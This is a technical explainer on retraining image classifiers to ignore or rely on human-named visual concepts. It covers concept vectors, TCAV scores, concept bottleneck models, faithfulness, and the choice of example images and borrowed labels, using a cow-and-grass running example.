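# Retraining an image classifier to rely on human-named visual concepts: examples, cost functions and architecture

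## What it means for a classifier to rely on named concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "horse" or "sheep". Engineers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This training does not specify which features of a photograph should determine the answer. A concept, in this field, is any visual property that people can name and recognise, such as "striped", "yellow belly" or "grass". In concept-based retraining, people later specify which concepts should or should not matter, and adjust the classifier until its output depends on them as intended.

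A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. The usual example is grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if most cows in the training photographs stand in meadows, a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it then mislabels a cow on a beach.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes such a cue. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cow photographs show grass and that photographs of other animals seldom do. The test photographs usually come from the same collection, where grass is just as common behind cows, so a classifier that detects only grass still scores well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list real cases, including a network that labelled horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and a pneumonia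 detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. The problem persists in models trained on far more data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 variants of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and describes correct answers that may rest on the background, such as the water around a water ouzel.

### Backbone, activations and head

A classifier of this sort is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For retraining, it helps to divide the chain in two at some layer. The layers up to and including that one form the backbone, which turns an image into activations, the numbers that the chosen layer outputs. The remaining layers form the head, which turns the activations into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In a small network, the last layer before the class scores may output 512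 activations, and the head may simply compute a weighted sum of them for each class.

A cow classifier can rely on grass only if the backbone's activations encode grass in some form and the head gives that encoding weight. A repair can therefore change the head alone, leaving the backbone frozen, or change both.

A classifier usually represents a property such as "grass" as a pattern across many activations rather than in a single one. A concept vector describes this pattern as a direction, and moving the activations in that direction makes them more like those of grassier images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept vectors under the name "concept activation vectors" in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They find the direction by separating the activations of images that show the concept (the positive set) from those of images that do not (the negative set).

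### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

The cow score's sensitivity to grass is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the grass direction. If a stands for the activations, h(a) for the cow score and v for the grass direction, a concept vector of length 1, the sensitivity is the limit of (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε as ε shrinks to zero. This is a directional derivative, and it can be computed by multiplying the gradient of h at a entry by entry with v and adding up the products.

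Suppose a photograph of a cow in a meadow has just two activations, (2, 3), and the head computes the cow score as a₁ + 2a₂, which gives 8. If the grass vector is (0.6, 0.8), a step of 0.1 along it leads to (2.06, 3.08) and raises the score to 8.22. The sensitivity to grass is therefore 0.22 / 0.1 = 2.2. A different head, which computes 4a₁ − 3a₂ + 9, scores the photograph 8 both before and after the step, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. This head gives the original photograph the same score with no sensitivity to grass, which is roughly the goal of retraining.

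However, this measure only captures the effect of small changes. If the head is nonlinear, the cow score may barely change when a very grassy photograph becomes slightly more or less grassy, but still fall sharply when the grass is removed completely.

Kim and colleagues summarized sensitivity across a whole class with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. If 170 of 200 cow photographs have a positive sensitivity to grass, the TCAV score is 0.85. The score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so it is a poor measure of how much retraining has reduced the classifier's reliance on a concept. With a head that is a plain weighted sum, like the ones above, the sensitivity is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Retraining that cut the sensitivity from 2.2 to 0.01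 would leave the score at 1.

The TCAV score has decent support as a tool for inspection. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, and varied how often the word agreed with the class. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed approximately whether a network had used the image or the word, and the TCAV scores followed that result closely for cabs and cucumbers. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, did much worse. Fifty people who were shown these maps identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

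Grass and cows, however, are harder to separate than captions and vegetables because they often appear together. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes an objection by Goyal and colleagues: if vertical lines are always red and horizontal ones always green, the TCAV score for colour is high even if the network responds only to the direction of the lines. A grass vector could have the same problem if the example images of grass also tend to contain cows.

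### Ignoring a concept, using a concept, or routing everything through concepts

Kim and colleagues designed their method to work "without any retraining or modification" of the network. In one test, they examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found that for mild cases it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade. The network also often graded mild cases too high. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance, but the method offered no way to do so.

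Later work turned a classifier's sensitivity to a concept into a training signal. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) adds a concept loss to the training cost, a term that raises or lowers the network's reliance on a concept. The existing network is then trained for a few more rounds without changing its architecture. In the paper's example of a cow classifier that focuses too much on grass, the term makes the network ignore "grass". The term can also be reversed to make the network use a concept such as "horns".

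These two jobs often belong together, because a classifier trained to ignore grass could rely on the animal's shape instead, or just as well on fences.

A more drastic approach is to route every prediction through named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) insert a concept layer with one unit per named concept, and the head computes the class from those units alone. For the cow photograph, the layer might output 0.9 for "horns", 0.7 for "udder" and 0.95 for "grass". *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on such models, states the underlying assumption that, given the concept scores, the image holds no further information about the class.

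A concept layer also permits intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept score with a chosen value and observing the new output. For example, changing the "grass" score from 0.95 to 0 shows how much of the cow score came from it. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world. It therefore shows how the model responds to its own grass score, but not whether grass has anything to do with cows.

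After routing, the cow classifier can still rely on grass if "grass" is one of the units, because the head can give that unit a large weight. But the weight is now visible, and someone can set it to zero.

The evidence for these approaches also concerns different goals. Gupta and Narayanan classify concept layers as a way to improve interpretability, and methods built on concept vectors as a way to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on images unlike the training data. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a biased classifier when training images are few and the spurious cue is very strong. The methods that use explanations of the network, two of which use concept vectors, generally did better than two standard methods that don't use explanations. However, the most consistent of the five uses no concept vector. It adds training images that have been altered just enough to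 change the network's answer. The results therefore support using explanations to correct a classifier, but are weaker evidence for concept vectors in particular.

### What "faithful" can mean

Papers on all of these methods promise that the result will be "faithful", and they do not mean the same thing by it.

In one usage, a concept score is "faithful" if it matches its name. A unit called "horns" should score high when the image contains horns. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls the step from activations to concept scores faithful if it minimizes the expected error against the true concepts on images from the task at hand.

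Other papers measure whether the output depends on the concepts. *FACE* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if the concepts it highlights are those the model uses to predict, and tests this by removing concepts from the activations and recording how fast accuracy drops. For models that have both a concept layer and a path around it, *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes measuring the share of images whose predicted label stays the same when that path is removed.

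The oldest of these usages is about explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) apply the idea to images and ask how well one can reproduce the network's outputs from the explanation alone.

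Each of these properties can hold without the others. Suppose the cow classifier has two heads on one backbone. One correctly scores "horns", "udder" and "grass". The other computes "cow" directly from the activations, mainly from the pattern for grass. A caption under the result reads "cow, because of horns and udder". The scores match their names, but the class does not depend on them and the caption is false. Koh and colleagues note that editing a concept score in this type of model does not change the class.

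If the direct path is removed, the class depends only on the concept scores, but a score can still have the wrong name, as when the unit labelled "horns" responds to grass. If the caption comes from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, it may cite the udder regardless of what the head computed. Jacovi and Goldberg use such a generator as their example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

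An explanation can also be accurate when a named unit does not detect its concept and the classifier does not use that unit. For the two-number classifier, "the cow score is 8 because 2 + 2 × 3 = 8" exactly describes the head's computation. It would still do so if someone added a unit labelled "horns" that responds to fences and is not connected to the head.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a less artificial case, a network whose output depends on its concepts because each class score is exactly the sum of their contributions. For one image of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score. But an algorithm discovers the concepts, people interpret them afterwards, and some match nothing in the existing human annotations.

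It is fairly well documented that a concept's score may not measure the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that saliency maps for "leg color" did not mark the bird's leg, although this evidence is weaker than it looks because saliency maps did poorly with Kim and colleagues' volunteers. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts describe. The scores of several of those concepts went up, while the species label stayed correct.

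High accuracy on the classes does not show that a classifier relies on named concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a concept layer whose units are meaningless random mixtures of the activations can reach competitive accuracy, because enough random mixtures preserve the information the head needs. This is closely related to leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the class that is not part of the concept's meaning.

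Even when "rely" is used in a single sense, tests for it can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established tests of whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. It concludes that the choice of test should be justified by how people will use the explanation. The proof covers explanations in terms of input features, but measures for concept-based explanations are hardly better. Kumar and Ahuja found that earlier measures failed the basic check that an explanation should score lower as its concepts become more random.

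The requirements for the cow classifier depend on its intended use. Someone who wants it to ignore grass needs a vector that represents grass and an output that no longer depends on it; an exact account of the rest of the computation is useful but not necessary. Someone who wants to correct the classifier by hand, score by score, needs every score to match its name and the predicted class to respond to changes in the scores. A concept layer provides only part of this by construction, and Jacovi and Goldberg are right that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

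### The order of the choices

A team first chooses which concepts to suppress or promote or, for a concept layer, draws up a complete list. Knab and colleagues say such a list has to be sufficient for the task and still small enough for people to inspect. The team then collects example images for each concept and uses them to find a direction in the network's activations. With this direction, it can write a cost function that penalises or rewards reliance on the concept. The team also decides whether to keep the network's structure and change only its parameters, or to build in a concept layer. In practice it often has to decide this earlier, since the units of a concept layer may make a separate direction unnecessary. Finally, it tests the classifier on images that show the class without the concept or the concept without the class, such as cows on beaches and meadows without cows.

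An error in one step of this sequence affects the steps after it. If the example images of grass are mostly pastures with cattle in them, the vector points partly towards cattle, and a cost function that suppresses it also suppresses some of the evidence for cows. The sensitivity to "grass" will still fall as planned, so the error will be visible only when the classifier is tested on the images of cows on the beach.

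## Choosing the concepts and the positive and negative images

When a team wants its cow classifier to ignore grass, it already knows the concept is grass, usually because someone examined the classifier's mistakes. Routing every prediction through named concepts takes a whole list of them, so the team needs a source for that list.

### Where the list comes from

In the early work on concept layers, experts listed the concepts and annotated the images with them. Many later projects ask a language model or a vision-language model to propose the concepts. In others, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the network's activations, and people or a language model then name them. Knab and colleagues call approaches that start with named concepts "top-down" and those that start with patterns "bottom-up".

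The better way to choose concepts depends on what the list is for. Someone who knows cattle, or a language model trained on text about them, will list horns, udders and hooves, but is unlikely to mention grass or a copyright tag in the corner of the image. The network's own patterns can include such cues, so they are a better source of concepts to suppress. But there may be hundreds or thousands of these patterns, and some have no obvious name.

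### Sufficient for the task, short enough to read

A concept layer works as intended only if its list of concepts is sufficient, meaning that the image gives no further information about the class once the concept scores are known. Formally, P(y | x, c) = P(y | c), where x is the image, c is its concept scores and y is the class.

A list of "four legs", "tail" and "hooves" fails this condition because cows and horses get the same three scores, although they are easy to tell apart in a photograph. If the two animals are equally common, the head can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Adding "horns" helps identify horned cows, and adding "udder" helps identify some of the others.

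Knab and colleagues describe two possible results when the list of concepts omits information the classifier needs. The classifier may lose that information and become less accurate, or the information may leak into the scores for the listed concepts. For example, training might push the "tail" score to 0.8 for cows and 0.9 for horses, which restores the accuracy but gives the score a second, unnamed meaning.

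Sufficiency also depends on the photographs used to measure it. If grass is common behind cows and rare behind other animals, adding "grass" to the list improves its predictions of the labels. Some methods that Knab and colleagues review build a list step by step, adding candidates by how useful they are for the task. Such a method would probably pick grass early. It is safer to measure sufficiency on photographs where the suspected cue no longer predicts the class.

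A longer list of concepts is more likely to be sufficient, but it is harder to use. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes a scene classifier had chosen. They recognised 71.7 per cent of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, 61.0 per cent with 16 and 56.8 per cent with 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 per cent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64.

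The paper concludes that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier has 112, and Broden, a widely used collection of images with concept labels, has 1,197. The limit of 32 is uncertain, though. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and participants were already getting worse at it between 8 and 16. They guessed the classifier's answer about as accurately with 32 concepts (63.6 per cent) as with 8 (64.8 per cent). They also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer who spends a week debugging a cow classifier may cope with a longer list.

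Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well a network can detect the concepts. They fitted a linear classifier for each Broden concept to the activations of a ResNet18, a small standard image network, and measured its average precision, which is high when the top-scoring images show the concept. After an adjustment for how common each label is, the median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. For birds the gap was wider, with 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the classes. The class "pasture" reached 19.2 per cent, but "field", one of the main concepts in its explanation, reached 6.8 per cent.

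A network that detects pastures better than fields probably doesn't recognise pastures by first recognising fields. The comparison favours classes such as pasture, because the whole network was trained on them, while each concept, such as field, was detected only by a linear classifier on activations learned for another task. Even so, it makes sense to check that a simple classifier can detect a concept from the backbone's activations before adding that concept to the list.

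### Positive images: patches, scenes or the task's own photographs

The next step is to collect images that show the concept. For grass, these could be patches of turf that fill the frame, whole scenes such as lawns and football pitches, or photographs from the classification task itself, where grass appears behind the cows.

Patches contain almost nothing but the concept. But the classifier is never given a bare patch in normal use, and its activations for an image filled with grass may not resemble its activations for a strip of grass under a cow.

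An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows that clean patches do not guarantee a good concept vector. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which every zero was red, then computed a vector for "red" from red patches and patches of other colours. The vector's cosine similarity with the network's activations (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was −0.023 for the red patches themselves and −0.019 for red zeros. Both are so close to zero that the vector hardly represented red. In DINO, a large network trained on varied images, the same procedure gave 0.084 for red patches and −0.013 for red zeros, so the patches at least scored higher than the zeros, as they should.

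Taking concept examples from the task's own images avoids the mismatch between patches and normal images. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, uses X-rays labelled "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) as positives and those without the label as negatives. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, suggest defining "red" by the 100 validation images with the strongest red channel. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend example images distributed like the training data.

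This recommendation has a drawback for a spurious cue, because the photographs most like the training data show grass and cows together. Pfau and colleagues require every class to be equally common in each concept's image set. That would solve the problem if the team has enough photographs of cows that are not on grass.

A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the frame. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for stripes from pictures in which the stripes were always on the left, and the vectors represented "stripes on the left". On photographs of skin lesions, their vector for dark borders depended mainly on the top edge. Flipping the example images at random made the vector better at separating positives from negatives, although it stayed lopsided. Grass is usually at the bottom of a photograph, so a positive set for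 grass should include crops that show it at several heights.

### Each negative set gives "grass" a different meaning

A simple way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the mean activations of the negative images from those of the positive images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that several seemingly different methods give nearly the same result when the two sets are equally large. The negative set therefore affects the vector as much as the positive set does, although Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negative set "rather arbitrary".

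A toy network with three activations, for grass, cow and outdoors, shows the effect. In this network, the mean of each activation over a set of photographs is the share of photographs that show that property. All the positive images show grass outdoors, and 60 per cent also contain a cow, so their mean is (1, 0.6, 1). The cow score is a weighted sum of the activations, with a weight of 2 for cow and 0 for outdoors. Retraining changes the weight for grass until the sensitivity to the "grass" vector is zero.

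| Negative set | Its mean (grass, cow, outdoors) | Resulting "grass" vector | Final weight for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 |
| Other ground without animals | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.6, 0) | −1.2 |
| Cows on other ground | (0, 1, 1) | (1, −0.4, 0) | 0.8 |
| Other ground, 60 per cent with a cow | (0, 0.6, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Using random photographs as negative images gives a vector that represents something like "outdoor meadow with cattle". Retraining the classifier against this vector makes grass count as evidence against cows, so a cow in a meadow scores lower than the same cow on a beach. Using photographs of sand or snow without animals as negatives removes "outdoors" from the vector but not "cattle".

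A negative set of only cows has the opposite effect. It contains a larger share of cows than the positive set, so the vector points slightly away from cows, and the classifier still treats grass as evidence for a cow when its measured sensitivity is zero. Removing only the classifier's reliance on grass requires a negative set with the same share of cows as the positive set.

Even that set differs from the positives in more than the absence of grass, because something else has to cover the ground. If all the negative images are beaches, the vector represents "grass rather than sand", with a component of 1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the images are split equally between sand, snow, soil, straw and tarmac, each of these has a component of only −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues saw this effect in a trained network, where the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

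Random images remain the usual negatives because they are easy to collect and need no labels. Pfau and colleagues instead set each concept against all the others on the list, and *ConEx* (2026) does the same with cut-out image regions.

An image of a rival concept must show that concept and lack the target. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study, finds such images automatically. A language model proposes the rival concepts, a search retrieves candidate images, and another model checks each image for both conditions, because many retrieved images did not clearly show the intended concept. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), also about the brain, favors close rivals because coarse information about the scene is often enough to reject a random alternative, so a model may never learn the finer distinction.

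Ideally, each positive image would have a matching negative image that differs only in the concept. Pfau and colleagues could make such pairs because their concepts, the contrast of tissue images and the textures of clothes, were easy to edit. They then measured how much of the change in activations between the two images a single direction could reproduce. It reproduced 37 to 84 per cent of the change for contrast, depending on the layer, but at most 44 per cent for textures. Some concepts may therefore have no good vector in a given layer, however carefully someone picks the images.

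Ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even a handwritten 2 and 3 differ in style and stroke width. It forms approximate pairs by matching images from the two groups to minimize the total distance between their activations. This works only if the distance reflects the properties that should stay the same. For the concept of grass, the matching would have to pair a cow in a meadow with a similar cow on sand, not with another greenish scene.

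### Evidence that concepts get mixed up

Two concepts are entangled when the vector for one also represents the other. Nicolson and colleagues consider a "grass" vector entangled with "cow" if images with cows always lie further along it than images without cows.

They tested the consequences on synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes. In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely; in another, all the red shapes were triangles. They trained a network on each version and used the TCAV score to measure how sensitive the class "striped triangles" was to various concepts. With the balanced data, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When all the red shapes were triangles, "red" had a high score too.

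Colour was irrelevant to this class, and the second network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The more likely explanation is that the vector for "red" partly represented "triangle", although the network could still have given red a little weight.

The same problem occurs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows that the two concepts get similar vectors and proposes a way to separate them afterwards. *ICON decomposition* (2026) traces such confusion to analysing concepts one at a time.

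Nicolson and colleagues computed vectors for medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" in a network that detects melanoma, using 70 images per concept. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors separated positives from negatives with an accuracy of 50 to 65 per cent, in some cases no better than guessing. Accuracy rose only to between 60 and 75 per cent when the team instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking any such structures.

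But the vectors for opposite concepts now resembled each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to that of any other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set is responsible. This is plausible because both vectors are computed by subtracting the same mean for "no structures", so both partly represent the presence of structures. Using images of irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones would remove this shared component. The team decided that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful conclusion about the medical concepts.

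Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts twice in a network that classifies scenes, once with example images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, averaging 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal on a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". For comparison, two random directions in a layer with 512 activations typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

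The directions learned from the two collections can both be accurate and still differ, because a large layer has many directions that separate the same two groups of images. It is less clear why they differ so much. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the mix of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. However, the positive and negative images changed together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered more. For the rarer concepts, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

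### How many images

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) measured the part of this chance variation that comes from sampling random negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the positive images fixed, drew N random images as negatives, with N between 10 and 300, and recomputed the vector 50 times for each N. The variance, summed over the vector's components, fell roughly as 1/N. For one layer of a ResNet-50 and vectors computed as a difference of means, their fitted curve is 7.24/N + 0.01, which gives about 0.73 for 10 images, 0.08 for 100 and 0.03 for 300. They found similar behaviour for text, tables and several other networks.

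The TCAV score did not always stabilize in the same way. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for an image whose sensitivity is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging several runs to get a stable score. To get a stable direction, which retraining needs, they recommend using as many random images as possible in a single run.

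Adding random images to the negative set cannot make up for a shortage of positives. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of a difference-of-means vector as Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋, where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations in the positive and negative sets, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of images. If both sets have the same covariance, the vector's covariance with 50 positives and 50 negatives is 0.04 times that of either set. Raising the negatives to 1,000 lowers this factor to 0.021, and it stays above 0.02 however many more are added. With 150 images in each set, it is 0.013. Concepts in Broden have about 50 images on average, so for many of them it may be better to look for more positives.

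A stable vector can still be wrong. In the toy network, a million random photographs would give a very precise estimate of the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), but that vector would still include the contribution from cattle.

Schnoor and colleagues also showed how much someone can manipulate the results. They altered a concept vector to raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes, working directly on a network's activations. This is a deliberate worst case, and it does not show how often a reasonable choice of negative images misleads anyone.

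### Why retraining may hardly notice the difference

One experiment seems to contradict all this. Gupta and colleagues retrained a gender classifier on BFFHQ, a collection of face photographs in which the women are young and the men old. On test photographs of old women and young men, the original classifier was right 56.9 per cent of the time. The team used a concept loss to make it ignore age, and tried several sets of example images:

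| Images used to define age | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Old women against women, young men against men | 63% |
| Old faces against young faces | 62.8% |
| Old faces and young faces, each against a mix of all ages | 62.8% |
| Old faces and young faces, each against random internet images | 63% |

They conclude that the method is stable across concept sets. The differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.8 points for the 63 per cent result.

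This can be true even if concept vectors are as fragile as the other studies suggest. In the toy network, random photographs and empty beaches gave noticeably different vectors, but retraining ended with almost the same weight for grass, −1.25 and −1.2. The vectors differed mainly in their "outdoors" component, which the cow score did not use. Retraining is affected only by differences that matter to the output, whereas cosine similarity reflects all of them. Both results were still wrong, so getting similar results from different images does not show that retraining worked.

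The method also has some protection against bad vectors. Gupta and colleagues computed their vectors in DINO, translated them into the smaller network's activations, and discarded any that separated the two image sets with an accuracy of 0.7 or less. That rule would have discarded all of Nicolson and colleagues' medical vectors based on random negatives. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of images. With vectors from the biased classifier itself, accuracy was only 59.4 per cent.

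Finally, the test was fairly mild. Every version used faces of old or young people, and the changes were mostly to the comparison images, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced all the images. The total gain was also only about six percentage points, which left little room for the versions to differ.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) offers some further support for stability. It computed one set of vectors for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" from labels for whole images, and another from outlines of the objects. It then generated images to match each vector as closely as possible, and the two kinds of vector produced largely similar images. But similar images are weak evidence that two vectors would have the same effect in retraining. A more direct test would retrain one classifier separately with the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector for the same concept, then compare the results on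 images that break the usual correlation.

Gupta and colleagues found that about 150 example images worked best, but they found this with the coloured digits rather than the faces. That number is a reasonable starting point, though there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for photographs of cattle.

### A specification for "grass" and "horns"

Suppose a team wants to suppress "grass" and promote "horns". It has 950 photographs of cows on grass and 50 of cows elsewhere. The following sets keep everything except the concept as equal as possible:

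| | "Grass" | "Horns" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 positives | 60 lawns or meadows without animals, 60 with horses, sheep or dogs, 30 with cows | 75 horned cattle, 75 horned goats, sheep and antelopes |
| 150 negatives | The same numbers of each on other ground: 30 images each of sand, snow, soil, straw and tarmac | 75 hornless cattle, 75 hornless goats, sheep and antelopes |
| Equal in both sets | Species, size of the animal, light, height of the ground in the frame | Species, visible head, angle, share of images with grass |
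| Check on further images | Cows on sand should score no higher for "grass" than horses on sand | Hornless cows should score no higher for "horns" than hornless goats |

The 30 photographs of cows on other ground are the most valuable images here. A photograph used here shouldn't also be used to test the retrained classifier, so using these 30 leaves only 20 such photographs for testing. A team that can't spare them could leave cows out of both the positive and the negative set. In the toy network this gives the same vector, (1, 0, 0), because a property cancels out whether it is absent from both sets or equally common in both. However, a real network may represent grass on an empty lawn differently from grass behind a cow.

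For "horns", hornless cattle are much better negatives than horses. Horses never have horns, but they differ from cattle in many other ways, so the vector would largely mean "cow rather than horse". Promoting it would reward the classifier for whatever it already uses to tell the two apart, possibly including grass. A cow with its head behind a fence belongs in neither set, because the photograph doesn't show whether it has horns. Knab and colleagues note that many concept layers have the same difficulty, since a score of zero can mean "absent", "unlikely" or "unknown".

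Balancing the classes and checking the vector on further images are fairly safe recommendations. There is no agreed rule for how many positive images are enough, whether to include bare patches, or how similar a rival concept should be. Pfau and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between candidate image sets. They shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept", compute vectors from the shuffled images, and prefer the set whose resulting sensitivity scores vary least. This makes real effects easier to detect but does not check whether the vector represents the named concept.

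No statistic can determine what a concept's name should cover, either. For example, whether antlers count as horns makes no difference to a classifier for cows and horses, but it matters a great deal to one that also has to recognise deer.

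## Borrowing concept labels from other datasets and from vision-language models

One person can sort the 300 example images for "grass" in an afternoon, but a concept layer may need labels for a hundred concepts. CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, has 112 concepts and about 4,800 training images in the usual split. Labeling every image for every concept would take more than 537,000 yes-or-no answers, or about 300 hours at two seconds per answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used 28,470 human labels to train a detector for just six bird concepts.

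Teams therefore borrow labels in one of two ways. They can train the concept layer on a separate collection that people have already labelled, such as Broden, and then apply it to the task's photographs. Or they can have a second model label the task's own photographs, which produces surrogate labels. CLIP, for example, turns both a photograph and the word "grass" into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists serves as the label. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase, draws boxes around whatever matches "grass", and the label is 1 if at least one box has a high enough confidence score. A team can also ask a language model that accepts pictures, "Is there grass in this image?"

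Schmalwasser and colleagues examined both kinds of borrowing in post-hoc concept layers, which sit on a trained backbone that stays frozen. As a formula, their definition of faithful concept scores requires that the parameters θ of the concept projection π, which turns activations into scores, minimise

E[L(π_θ(f(x)), c)],

where f(x) stands for the activations of image x, c for its true concept labels and L for a measure of error. The average E runs over the images of the task itself. A borrowed collection has the right labels but the wrong images, and surrogate labels have the opposite problem.

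### Labels from another collection

Images from a borrowed collection, like the lawns and football pitches considered earlier, may not resemble the task's own photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the damage with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on the task ≤ error on the borrowed collection + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here "error" is the average absolute difference between concept scores and true labels, and d measures how much the activations of the two collections differ. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the lowest combined error a single projection could reach on the two collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept has the same meaning in both. This is optimistic, since a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that one linear layer can recognise both lawns and pastures.

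To estimate d, they train a simple classifier, the domain discriminator, to predict from an image's activations which collection the image came from. If the discriminator misclassifies a share ε of the images, d is roughly 2(1 − 2ε). If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If ε is 0.4, d is also 0.4, so a unit with an error of 0.02 on Broden could have an error of up to 0.22 on the task, plus the two remaining terms. If ε is 0, d is 2 and the bound doesn't limit the error.

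Football pitches and cow photographs are easy to tell apart, so the bound will often guarantee very little. It is more useful for ranking collections. Across four sets of synthetic images, the estimate of d correlated at more than 0.9 with the error that the shift actually added. For CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85. Computing the estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so it is an easy first check.

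The CUB result is harder to interpret than the synthetic one. The team had to match concepts by hand, and some matches were inexact, such as "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden. It also took the positive images from one dataset and the negative images from the other. A vector trained on beaks from Broden and beakless images from CUB can separate them by dataset instead of by beak, so part of the measured error may come from the choice of negatives.

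### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones do not

Surrogate labels avoid this shift, but some of them are wrong. How much harm they do depends on which images have the wrong labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose that 400 photographs receive "boat" labels from two sources. One source flips a quarter of the true labels at random, and the other labels all water as "boat":

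| Photographs | Average label, random flips | Average label, water counts as "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a boat on water | 0.75 | 1 |
| 100 with water but no boat | 0.25 | 1 |
| 200 on dry land | 0.25 | 0 |

Both sources mislabel 100 photographs. One flips labels at random, so the average label is still higher only for photographs with a boat, and a unit trained on many such photographs learns to detect boats. The other source's labels train the unit to detect water instead, and adding more photographs would reinforce this error.

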